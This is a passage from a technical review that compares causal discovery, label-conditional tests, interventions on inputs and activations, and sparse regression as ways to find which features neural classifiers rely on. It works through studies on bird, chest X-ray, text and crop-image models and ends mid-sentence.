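The count combines causes with possible causes, so an attribute could score highly even if all its edges were o→, which is compatible with no influence on the output. This matters here because a bird's species affects its wings, its bill and hundreds of other traits. If the network recognized species by something the 26 attributes miss, wing shape would still correlate with the output, and conditioning on the other attributes wouldn't remove the correlation.

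A low count is also hard to interpret, because the attributes that seemed irrelevant may just have been hard to test. FCI could condition on up to four attributes at a time. Four attributes with five values each have 625 combinations, so the 3,538 images average fewer than six per combination. A test with so little data often misses a real dependence, and FCI then deletes the edge.

### Chest X-rays

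The second real test used 239 chest X-rays: 120 in which a radiologist had identified pneumonia, and 119 controls drawn at random from films reported as having "no findings". The macro-features were seven findings extracted from the radiology reports, including effusion (fluid around the lung), atelectasis (partial collapse), infiltration and nodules. ResNet18 classified about 75% of the test films correctly. Over 100 bootstrap samples, atelectasis, infiltration and effusion were the findings most consistently identified as possible causes of its output. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia, while nodules, which probably aren't, had little apparent effect.

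The choice of controls undermines this result. No control has any of the seven findings, so every film with a finding is a pneumonia film. Each finding will therefore correlate with the output of any network that detects pneumonia reasonably well.

Suppose a network ignores infiltration but correctly classifies 75% of pneumonia films and 75% of controls. If 40% of the pneumonia films show infiltration, the network will answer "pneumonia" for about 75% of the films with infiltration and 44% of those without. With 239 films, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Conditioning on the other findings wouldn't remove the gap, because the films with no other findings would still include all the controls.

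If a finding appeared in only 5% of the pneumonia films, that would be six films, too few for a reliable test. A common finding would therefore look like a possible cause and a rare one would look irrelevant, even if the network used neither. Selecting films by their diagnosis, which was not in the table, also breaks FCI's assumption about how cases enter the sample.

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP, and the missing check

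Sani and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on both networks. The X-ray maps had the same weakness as LIME's bird maps, because they highlighted large parts of the lung without showing whether the network responded to effusion or to pneumothorax. Each map also describes a single image, so it is hard to generalize from the maps to the network's overall behaviour.

These advantages come from using macro-features, so they are not evidence for causal discovery. LIME and SHAP received pixels, while FCI received a table with columns such as "wing shape". A regression of the predictions on the same table would also have identified wing shape. To show that FCI adds something, we would need to compare it with a method that uses the same features but doesn't try to separate causes from correlates.

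Editing the images would be a more direct check. If effusion causes the output, adding effusion to an X-ray should change the prediction. Sani and colleagues did not edit any images, but they propose doing so in future work. They call their assessment of the results "subjective" and note that they have no expertise in birds or lungs. Both of the audits they cite as examples, however, relied on interventions. In one, researchers compared a skin-cancer classifier's outputs on photographs of the same lesions before and after purple highlighting. In the other, Google's image-labelling tool labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", and the label changed to "monocular" after someone crudely lightened the skin in the picture.

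### Graphs for a text classifier

The bird attributes came from human annotators, which is expensive. In 2023, Robeer, Bex and colleagues, in *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, applied the method to text, where software can compute many features. Their model was DistilRoBERTa, a language model with 82 million parameters, which they trained to sort Reddit comments into positive, negative, neutral and ambiguous. It was right on 73.1% of test comments. They ran FCI on its predictions for 5,027 comments, with up to 24 features in three groups:

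- Thirteen features related to the task, such as the number of words associated with joy and the average valence of the words (how positive they are).
- Six that might make the model unreliable, such as the length of the comment.
- Five related to fairness, such as the number of words that indicate a man or a woman.

One of their graphs covers the 13 task features and whether the model answered "positive". Another covers all 24 features and the full four-way answer. Three features show how the results differ:

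| Feature | Edge to "positive" or not | Edge to the four-way answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | → | ↔ |
| Dominance (how dominant or submissive the words are) | ↔ | → |
| Presence of an emoji | ↔ | None |

The two results for valence contradict each other. If changing a comment's valence changes whether the model answers "positive", it also changes the four-way answer. But ↔ means that valence does not cause the four-way answer, so at least one graph must be wrong. The results for emojis also conflict. In the larger graph, the emoji feature has no edges and is independent of the four-way answer, so it should also be independent of whether that answer is "positive". The results for dominance could both be right, because dominance might affect only the choice among the other three labels.

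Robeer and colleagues measured stability by comparing each graph with a majority vote over five graphs fitted to random 80% subsamples. The average score was 0.988 out of 1. But the score depends only on whether edges are present, not on their marks, so it couldn't reveal the contradiction over valence. Pairs of variables that both graphs leave unconnected also count as agreement. The full graph has 300 pairs, so its score of 0.98 corresponds to about six disagreements.

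Robeer and colleagues also trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to test how well the features predict the model's answers. With all 24 features, its F1 score was 0.42 for the four-way answer, 0.60 for "positive" and 0.03 for "ambiguous". With only the five fairness features, it scored 0.01 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" and "ambiguous". They conclude that indicators of protected attributes barely affect the model.

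That conclusion is too strong. The model called about 11% of the comments ambiguous. If mentioning a woman doubled this share to 22%, the best guess for comments that mention one would still be "not ambiguous", so the random forest could score 0 despite a large bias. Replacing the gendered words and rerunning the model would be a more sensitive test. Robeer and colleagues list such interventions as future work.

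### Testing each feature given the true label

Species and diagnosis are a problem in the image studies because they make many features correlate with the output at once. One remedy is to hold the true label fixed. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Reimers, Runge and Denzler proposed a test that does this for one feature at a time, without building a graph. The test counts a feature as relevant to the model if the feature and the output are dependent given the label.

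The argument rests on Reichenbach's common cause principle that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or something else causes both. The output comes after the feature, so the output can't cause the feature. Reimers and colleagues assume that the true label is the only possible common cause, so any dependence that remains when the label is fixed must come from the feature's influence on the output.

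The test was checked on a network whose workings were known. The network had to distinguish a box from a cross in noisy images, and it was small enough that it could detect only one pattern of 3 × 2 pixels. Seven such patterns appear in the box and never in the cross. Each of the seven explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the output, so correlation couldn't reveal which one the network used. After conditioning on the label, only the pattern the network had learned was significantly related to the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

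This is better evidence than the bird and X-ray graphs, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the example suits the test unusually well, because the images within each class differ only by noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The patterns the network ignores are therefore unlikely to correlate with the one it uses.

The test fails in the earlier example with C, S and Y. Model B outputs C and ignores S, but S and Y are both noisy copies of C. C still varies when Y is fixed, and S varies with it. The partial correlation between S and B's output given Y is 0.58, so the test would wrongly identify S as relevant. Real X-rays could cause the same error. Among patients with a collapsed lung, those with larger collapses may be more likely to have a chest drain. A model that used only the lung's appearance could then give higher scores to X-rays with drains, even within the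 group labelled "pneumothorax".

The test can also miss real reliance. If every film with a pneumothorax showed a drain and no other film did, the drain wouldn't vary within either group, so the test couldn't detect that a model relied on it. The test therefore misses any shortcut feature that matches the label perfectly, which is the kind a model is most likely to learn.

Reimers and colleagues also compared two classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, that identify 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs. They counted the kinds for which each feature was relevant:

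| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

They prefer ML-GCN because it seems to depend less on position. The small numbers for horizontal position are plausible, since ML-GCN's training included random left-right flips. But a large object can't have its centre near the edge of a picture, so area and position are related within every class. Some of the apparent reliance on position may be reliance on area.

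In another experiment, they tested whether a classifier used the yellow patches near the eyes or the white throat markings that distinguish two species of sparrow. They ran four tests, on the area and colour of each marking. None was significant, and they concluded that the classifier used neither marking. But they had only 120 images, and even a simple linear test on that many would miss a partial correlation of 0.2 about 40% of the time.

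The method is most useful for features that are difficult to edit. Reimers and colleagues give the example of a skin lesion's symmetry. There are many ways to make a symmetric lesion asymmetric, and each also changes its area, border or colour, so the result of an intervention would depend on which edit was chosen. Their test needs only a symmetry score for each photograph. They found symmetry relevant when a classifier identified seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not when it identified melanoma (p = 0.63).

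### Cauliflowers with hidden heads

*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) applied the label-conditional test to networks that judge from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. It compared a base model, the same model with its less reliable predictions corrected, and a network not trained on cauliflowers. It tested eight features on 194 images, using three independence tests because no single test works reliably for every kind of data.

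The base model's output depended on the recording date, the brightness of the image and the diameter of the cauliflower's head. The corrected model's output depended only on brightness and head diameter, and the untrained network's output depended on none of the eight features. The untrained network is a useful control because its result suggests that the test doesn't mark features as relevant for just any network.

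The positive results are harder to interpret. Date and brightness are related, probably because the weather differed between recording days, so a model that used only brightness could also appear to use the date. The result for head diameter is stranger, because leaves hide the head in the images. Penzel and colleagues infer that the network estimates head size from what is visible. That may be true, but enlarging the head without changing the leaves would not change the image, and so would not change the output. The network must be using something visible that is correlated with head size. The test can show that the output carries information about a feature, which is weaker than showing that the model relies on it.

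Penzel and colleagues also plotted the model's output against each relevant feature, separately for ready and unready plants. They caution that these plots don't show what it would predict if someone changed the feature.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Newer work uses language models to supply the features. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, had three language models perform tasks such as diagnosing a disease from a patient's description. Each model also proposed the concepts, such as sensitivity to light, and marked them in each text. It then rewrote the texts to change one concept at a time, which added combinations of concepts that were rare in the original data. A discovery algorithm that allows for feedback loops and hidden confounders built a graph from the results.

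No true graph exists for comparison, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues checked whether each variable's direct causes in the graph predicted it well. For the disease task, the direct causes predicted the model's answer with 63–67% accuracy, compared with an average of 56–61% for other sets of concepts. This is modest support for the graph, because the comparison excluded every set that contained all the direct causes, and good prediction doesn't establish causation.

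The method is also somewhat circular. The value of a concept is the model's own annotation of which diagnoses the concept supports, so it already contains part of the model's judgement about the answer. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these annotations may carry over into the graph. Comparing the model's answers before and after each change to the rewritten texts could have provided a more direct test.

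Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, also use FCI and present the results as explanations of why models make their predictions. But they ran it on recorded outcomes (who survived the sinking of the Titanic and which patients had diabetes), so their graphs contain Y where Sani and colleagues' contain Ŷ. The graphs may help explain who survived, but they would be the same for every model trained on those data, including one that ignored sex or passenger class. Salgado and colleagues note that they performed no interventions and describe the explanations as plausible hypotheses.

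Some of the researchers who developed and used label-conditional tests have since turned to interventions. Penzel and Denzler (2025) object in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* that the older test gives only a yes or no and doesn't show how a prediction would change for a particular image. They also cite a theorem that observational data can't, in general, answer questions about interventions. Their new method uses an image generator to gradually change one property, such as the darkness of an animal's fur, and tracks the model's output. Like Sani and colleagues' method, it doesn't need the model's weights, but it does require running the model on the edited images. An auditor who has only a record of past predictions can't do that and would still have to rely on methods like FCI.

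## The case for intervening on the model instead

Causal discovery is most useful where experiments are expensive or impossible, as in economics. But anyone with a copy of a trained network can experiment on it. They can, for example, run it again on the same X-ray with one detail changed, or pause it halfway, overwrite an activation and let it finish. If the weights are fixed and any randomness is turned off, the edit is the only difference between the two runs, so it must have caused any change in the output. Inferring the network's dependences from correlations therefore seems unnecessary when we could measure them.

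*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) formally describes a feedforward network as a causal graph, with arrows from each layer to the next and equations given by the weights. Substituting each layer's equations into the next removes the hidden layers and leaves arrows from the inputs straight to the output. No algorithm has to find these arrows, so the only remaining task is to measure their effects.

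Intervening on the model avoids several errors that causal discovery can make. In the earlier near-cancellation example, PC can miss the dependence on C in a model that outputs C − 0.9S plus noise. If we raise C by 1 and hold S fixed, the output rises by 1, apart from the noise. This test doesn't require faithfulness, because the effect of S can't cancel the effect of C when S is held fixed. It also doesn't require causal sufficiency, because a hidden common cause that makes C and the output move together in the data can't affect a value of C that we set ourselves.

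### What an intervention can establish

Joshi and colleagues agree that claims about what drives a model need interventions, but they don't think an intervention can be interpreted on its own. They ask researchers to state the estimand (the quantity that would answer the question), the intervention class (the changes the study allows) and the equivalence class (the explanations that those changes can't distinguish). They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, so they stay in the same equivalence class until they are tested with a magnet.

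For the chest drain, the estimand might be the average change in the pneumothorax score after removing the drain from the image, and the intervention class might be edits by one image generator. The equivalence class would then include a classifier that responds to the drain and another that responds to faint smudges the generator leaves behind. Erasing other objects of the same size would help distinguish the two.

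Their example of a language model that refuses harmful requests shows how far each kind of evidence goes:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
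| For one harmful prompt that the model obeyed, a change in activations would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

We can test a counterfactual, the third kind of claim, on a single prompt by running the network on it twice, once with the change and once without. Calling such claims very hard to verify in practice therefore seems too pessimistic in this case. The harder part is deciding which other activations to hold fixed, and whether the answer carries over to other prompts.

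Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. That share depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

### Changing the inputs

The simplest intervention sets one input feature to a chosen value and leaves the others alone. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect of setting feature xᵢ to α as

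E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The first term is the average output when xᵢ equals α in every case and the other features vary as usual. The baseline is the average of that term over xᵢ's range. In the earlier example, if S's range is centred on zero, the effect of setting S to s is 0.5s in model A and 0 in model B.

One can compute the first term by writing α into every training example and averaging the outputs. To save time, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the network with a quadratic approximation around the average input μ, which gives

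E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ tr(HΣ)

Here f is the network, H is the matrix of its second derivatives at μ, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The entry for xᵢ in μ is α, and the entries for xᵢ in Σ are zero because its value is fixed. This assumes that the inputs don't cause one another, though they may share hidden causes.

Averaging can also hide a model's reliance on a feature. If a model outputs C × S and C averages zero, the average effect of S is zero at every value of S, even though changing S alters almost every prediction.

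One of their experiments shows why the model itself has to be tested. They generated sequences in which only the first three numbers affect the label, and trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to 98.94% accuracy. Their method found that the third number had no effect. Because that looked like a mistake, they replaced each of the three numbers in turn with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed 9. Replacing the third changed none, and the average error stayed the same to four significant figures. The network had learned not to use the third number, although a perfect causal graph of the sequences and their labels would have included it.

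The same figures show a weakness of changing one feature at a time. Changing even the first number altered only 0.2% of predictions, probably because the second still supported the same answer. When features are redundant like this, an auditor has to change them together.

### Changing the activations

Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and lets the network finish its computation. If the output changes, the network was using that activation or something that depends on it.

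Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated, or deleted, sparse autoencoder features in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The team chose features that respond to a single word and its variants, because it is clear what deleting one should do. Deletion significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder they tested.

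But the result also depended on which family of autoencoders supplied the features. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. With two other families on the same language model, the damage was more lasting. Whether the model appears to need "the feature" for a word therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, so the new value is one that the network has actually produced. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Parasite Features* with addition. A language model completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91, which involves carrying a one, and "The sum of 18 and 11 is" with 29, which doesn't. To test whether some set of activations holds the carry:

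1. Run the model on both sums and record the activations.
2. Run the first sum again, but overwrite the chosen activations with those from the second.
3. Let the model finish. If the activations hold the carry and nothing else, the answer should be 81.

A successful patch shows that changing these activations is enough to change the answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful patch doesn't show the activations are necessary, because the model may have another route to the same result. They recommend patching in both directions. Putting activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether they can produce the behaviour, and the reverse patch tests whether the behaviour survives without them.

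Some methods intervene on the inputs but draw conclusions about the layers. In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) replace input features with a baseline value and record how the activations respond, which tests the effects of those features. They then build what they call a causal map of the network by merging neighbouring layers with similar activations and linking groups that are adjacent or similar. Similarity is a kind of correlation, so learning what a layer contributes would require changing that layer.

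### Screening the data, then editing the text

Interventions require a list of things to change, and statistics can supply one. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combine statistics and interventions in *UNMASK*, a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. Their main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on this task three times each.

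Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model 5,000 training pairs without their labels and had it propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. Removing duplicates and faulty programs cut the 625 candidates to 172. The researchers kept the patterns that were significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, then dropped overlapping ones and selected the top ten.

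The steps so far did not use the classifiers. The next step took pairs where a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong, and checked whether each classifier still gave that label unusually often. Both classifiers did so for all ten patterns.

GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The pattern's own program confirmed that it was gone, and a different language model checked the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as relied on if removing it lowered the probability of its usual label significantly and by more than 3 percentage points. Five of the ten show the range of results:

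| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio in the data | Mean change in that label's probability (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Long hypothesis compared with premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
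| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The edits confirmed the same nine patterns for BERT and the same six for RoBERTa in all three training runs. The strength of a pattern's association in the data predicted its effect on the model poorly, since shared words had a much lower odds ratio than opposite absolutes but a larger effect. Analyzing the data also could not have revealed the difference between the models, because both trained on the same pairs.

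The screen before the edits closely resembles the label-conditional test of Reimers and colleagues, since it tests whether a pattern and the output remain associated when the label is held to certain values. For RoBERTa, four patterns passed the screen but the edits didn't confirm them. For three of these, RoBERTa's probabilities moved by less than 3 points and the confidence intervals included zero, so the screen was probably wrong about them.

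The fourth is the pattern in the last row. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance, but the average shift of 7.4 points was well above their threshold. It must have failed the significance test, probably because there were too few examples. The pattern appears in about 1% of contradictions, or roughly 17 of the 5,000 pairs, so the result doesn't settle whether the model relies on it.

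The edits were fairly good, and 94 of 100 accepted rewrites that were checked kept the correct label. But when a pair contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each shift as an upper limit on that pattern's own effect.

Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns provided further support. Its accuracy on HANS, a test where shared words are misleading and guessing would score 50%, rose from about 52% to 65%.

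They repeated the procedure on CivilComments, about 269,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. Edits confirmed all ten selected patterns for both models, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. Derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Ravuru and Srivastava list this among the spurious patterns, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. The edits show that BERT relies on these words, but they can't show that the reliance is correlational, because that depends on what causes the label.

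Film reviews gave the opposite result. Words such as "awful" and "superb" were strongly associated with the label, yet edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test. This doesn't show that the classifier ignores such words, because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment and so could only replace one way of expressing an opinion with another. They tested whether the classifier needs those particular words. The intervention class excluded the more obvious test of making the review less negative.

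### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

A common objection is that editing activations, for example by setting a neuron to zero, can produce a combination that no real input causes. The model's response may then be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Patching helps, since each value comes from a real run, but mixing values from two runs can still produce such a combination.

Sutter and colleagues describe a subtler failure in which the patch works through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a language model might choose between "is" and "are" using one direction in its activations, which represents whether the subject is singular or plural. Adding a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but has no outgoing connections, would not change the model's behavior.

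Suppose the verb is plural when the number coordinate is above zero. With gender as the first coordinate and number as the second, "the man" might be (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5), so both take "is". If we patch along the diagonal between the two axes, we must add 1 to both coordinates of "the man" to give it the same position on that diagonal as "the woman". The result is (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, although its gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

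Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a combination of two directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. Methods that search for the best direction to patch can find such combinations because they select for any patch that produces the expected answer. Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map always exists under certain conditions, and they found one that linked gender to verb number in a real model, Pythia-1b.

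The carry in addition is a more worrying case, because a published benchmark had proposed it as a plausible feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activations that changed the tens digit as expected when they patched it. But deleting it only reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average. They acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the deletion, but it could evidently still add correctly without that part.

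Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues described patches that combine a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that is normally inactive, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also lie partly along directions that don't affect the output, so using such a direction doesn't by itself make a patch misleading.

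A successful patch isn't enough to rule out a parasite feature, so researchers can also delete the supposed feature and check whether ordinary inputs already lie where the patch implies they should. They did for the real rule linking a subject's number to its verb. Parasite features are also a problem only for learned directions inside the network, not for edits to its inputs. In the imagined model, replacing "man" with "woman" would leave the verb as "is", which correctly shows that the model doesn't rely on gender.

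### Edits that change more than one thing

Changing one feature of an input is simple only if that feature has its own column in a table. Fluid in the lungs has no such column, and an edit that adds it to an X-ray may also change the texture of the film or enlarge the heart, as often happened in *RoentMod*. Text has the same problem, and Ravuru and Srivastava concede that an edit can't hold every other property of a sentence fixed.

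This is a good reason to check edits, but a weak reason to prefer causal discovery, which has a similar problem when it uses hospital records. Patients with fluid in their lungs also differ from other patients in many ways, including some that nobody recorded. A radiologist can compare each edited film with its original and list the differences. An auditor can also compare the edit with a control, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches.

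Part of the difficulty is in asking about fluid alone, because fluid in a real chest compresses the lung. An edit that adds fluid but leaves the lung unchanged produces an X-ray that may never occur in a real patient. An edit that also compresses the lung is more realistic, but a change in the model's output could then be a response to either the fluid or the compression.

### Inputs that affect one another

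*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if changing those features would change the prediction, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, and no smaller set would do. The remaining features respond to the change according to a causal graph of the inputs.

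In their loan example, a network rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant has high expenses, an unsecured loan and a guarantor, but not a high income. If the features are independent, no single change alters the rating, and the causes are three pairs: income and expenses, income and the unsecured loan, and expenses and the unsecured loan. Under the assumed graph, income affects expenses, and a high income would remove this applicant's high expenses. Changing income therefore changes both, so income alone becomes a cause.

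In Strobel and colleagues' simulated problems, treating inputs as independent produced 59% more causes than using the graph, but found only a third of the correct ones. They also examined a network that flags households in a US food-aid programme for review. Ignoring the graph raised the median number of causes per decision from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious. They judged causes correct or spurious against a graph they took as given, so an error in the graph would change the results.

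Direct tests of reliance still work despite these results. We can change the income entry on a form, leave the expenses entry alone, and see whether the network uses income. This test doesn't show how the rating would change if the applicant got a better job, because expenses might change as well. Predicting that requires a causal graph of the inputs. Strobel and colleagues note that experts can draw this graph or an algorithm can learn it from data, so causal discovery may be useful for finding how features affect each other, even when we can measure how they affect the output.

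### When only records are available

Sometimes nobody can rerun the model. A company may release a model's past decisions but refuse access to the model, or may have deleted the version that made them. Sometimes there is no model yet. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of their method on RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers for testing reward models, which score such answers. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. This ratio describes the data and can't show whether any particular reward model relies on apologies.

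In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) tested how well records can replace interventions. They treat each input in turn like the dose of a drug. Their method weights the records to remove the correlation between that input and the others, then regresses the model's output on it. Hidden confounders are less of a problem than usual, because the output depends only on the inputs and the records contain all of them. But the method still needs each input to vary separately from the rest.

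Khademi and Honavar simulated data in which 3 of 12 features determined the label and the other nine were noise. They recorded a network's output for 1,000 cases and estimated the features' effects with six weighting methods. All six found significant effects for the three relevant features. Khademi and Honavar report that the methods found no significant effects for the other nine, but in four of the six, the p-value for the twelfth feature was 0.04, below their threshold of 0.05. One false positive isn't surprising, since nine independent tests at that threshold produce at least one 37% of the time.

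A bigger problem is that Khademi and Honavar judged the estimates by which features determined the label, rather than by which features the network used. They took the data design and the network from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. If this was the same network that ignored the third number, all six methods were wrong about that feature. This error is easy to make because the three relevant features rise and fall together.

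Another network they studied predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 measurements of the voice. All six methods found that predicted severity rises with age. But for one measure of jitter, the small irregularities in a voice's pitch, one method estimated an effect of −2,714 and another +23,826, both with p-values below 0.01. The data contain five measures of jitter, which probably vary too closely together for the methods to separate their effects. Changing one of them for a few patients and rerunning the network would show whether that measure raises or lowers their predicted severity, although a value that conflicts with the other four may be unlike anything in the training data.

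## The case for sparsity penalties as a cheaper substitute

An auditor who has only a table of features and predictions could fit a sparse regression instead of learning a causal graph. Lasso, the best-known sparse regression, adds an L1 penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, so the auditor can read off the features that remain. This takes much less computation than causal discovery, and in theory it should often give the same answer.

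Discovery algorithms work out how all the variables affect one another, but finding which features a model relies on requires only the edges into its output. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019) explains that, in a faithful graph, the variables that matter for predicting any one variable are its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable improves the prediction. A model's output has no effects among the features, so this set contains only its direct causes. In *Causality and Robust Optimization*, Yabe (2020) states that, under faithfulness, the direct causes of any variable that comes last in the causal order are the smallest set that makes it independent of all the other features. Yabe describes sparse regression as an approximate search for this set.

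For a linear model the proof is short and doesn't need faithfulness. Suppose the output is

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

where the noise is independent of the features and β is zero for every feature the model ignores. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. The covariances between the features and the output are then Σβ. With unlimited data, least-squares regression multiplies these by Σ⁻¹, which gives Σ⁻¹Σβ = β. The features with nonzero weights are therefore exactly the direct causes. Dropping a feature Xⱼ would raise the mean squared error by βⱼ² times the part of Xⱼ's variance that the other features can't predict, so every direct cause still helps when all the others are known.

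The proof assumes that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, because otherwise Σ would have no inverse. Yabe gives the example of two causes that are always equal. Either one predicts as well as both, so selection may miss one. The proof also assumes that the table includes every feature the model uses. If C is missing, a regression of model B's output on S gives S a weight of 0.5, although B does not use S.

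Regression avoids one of PC's errors. In the earlier example of a model that outputs C − S plus noise, PC misses the dependence on C, but regressing the output on both features returns the correct weights, 1 and −1.

### When lasso finds the right features

On a finite sample, least squares gives almost every feature a small nonzero weight. Lasso instead minimizes

mean squared error + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

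where a larger λ leaves fewer features. Even with unlimited data, it is sure to find the right set only under what statisticians call the irrepresentable condition. To check the condition for a feature F that the model ignores, regress F on the features the model uses. Add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any that belongs to a feature with a negative effect on the output. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

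*Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) gives an example with four uncorrelated causes and a fifth variable equally correlated with each. If all four effects are positive, the condition holds only when that correlation is below 1/4, though correlations of up to 1/2 are possible.

Suppose the correlation is 0.4 and each cause has a weight of 1. One unit of weight on F can partly replace 0.4 units on each of the four causes. The swap adds 1 to the sum of absolute weights and removes 1.6, so it reduces the penalty. It also increases the prediction error, but that increase grows with the square of the amount swapped, so for a small enough swap the penalty always falls by more than the error rises. With λ = 0.1, lasso gives F a weight of about 0.08, and more data won't remove it.

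*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) notes that highly correlated features can easily violate the condition. Whether the condition holds also depends on the features' units. In the running example, S is C plus noise, so its coefficient on C is exactly 1, the limit. Recording S in units half as large would double the coefficient, and lasso would then give S some weight. Rescaling both features to variance 1 instead reduces the coefficient to 0.71.

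Lasso can also drop real causes. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it shrinks every weight by λ/2 and removes any weight smaller than λ/2.

A variant called adaptive lasso fixes the problem with F. It runs lasso twice, with a heavier penalty the second time on features that received small weights the first time. In the example, the four causes get about 0.92 each in the first run, so the second run penalizes F about 11 times as heavily as each cause, and the swap no longer reduces the total penalty. Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, proved that adaptive lasso can recover a whole causal graph without the irrepresentable condition, though the graph must be sparser. Their method requires a known order of the variables and regresses each variable on those before it.

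In Shojaie and Michailidis's simulations, with 100 cases and 50 to 200 variables, both kinds of lasso made fewer errors than PC. The comparison gave lasso an advantage, because PC used the order of the variables only to direct its edges at the end. When they shuffled the order, PC did better on small, dense graphs and lasso did better on large, sparse ones. An auditor needs to know only that the output comes last, which is much less than the full order.

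### Auditing a model and training one

A sparse regression fitted to a finished model's outputs is called a surrogate because it imitates the model. A developer can instead add the sparsity penalty to the loss during training, which changes the model and what it relies on.

The theory suits surrogates well, since a model's output always comes after its inputs. The main risk is that the surrogate has the wrong form. Suppose a model outputs C², and S is C² plus noise of variance 1. Changing S doesn't change the output, yet a linear surrogate gives S a weight of 2/3 and C a weight of zero, because C² and C are uncorrelated. Adding a squared term for C would fix this, but the auditor would have to know to include it.

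A training penalty has a different weakness. The regression now predicts the target Y, and some features may be effects of Y, as in the earlier example of photographs labelled by biopsy. Even if selection works perfectly, the model can still rely on those effects.

### Five penalties against shortcuts

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties in training. Their models predict Y from a weighted sum of three groups of features:

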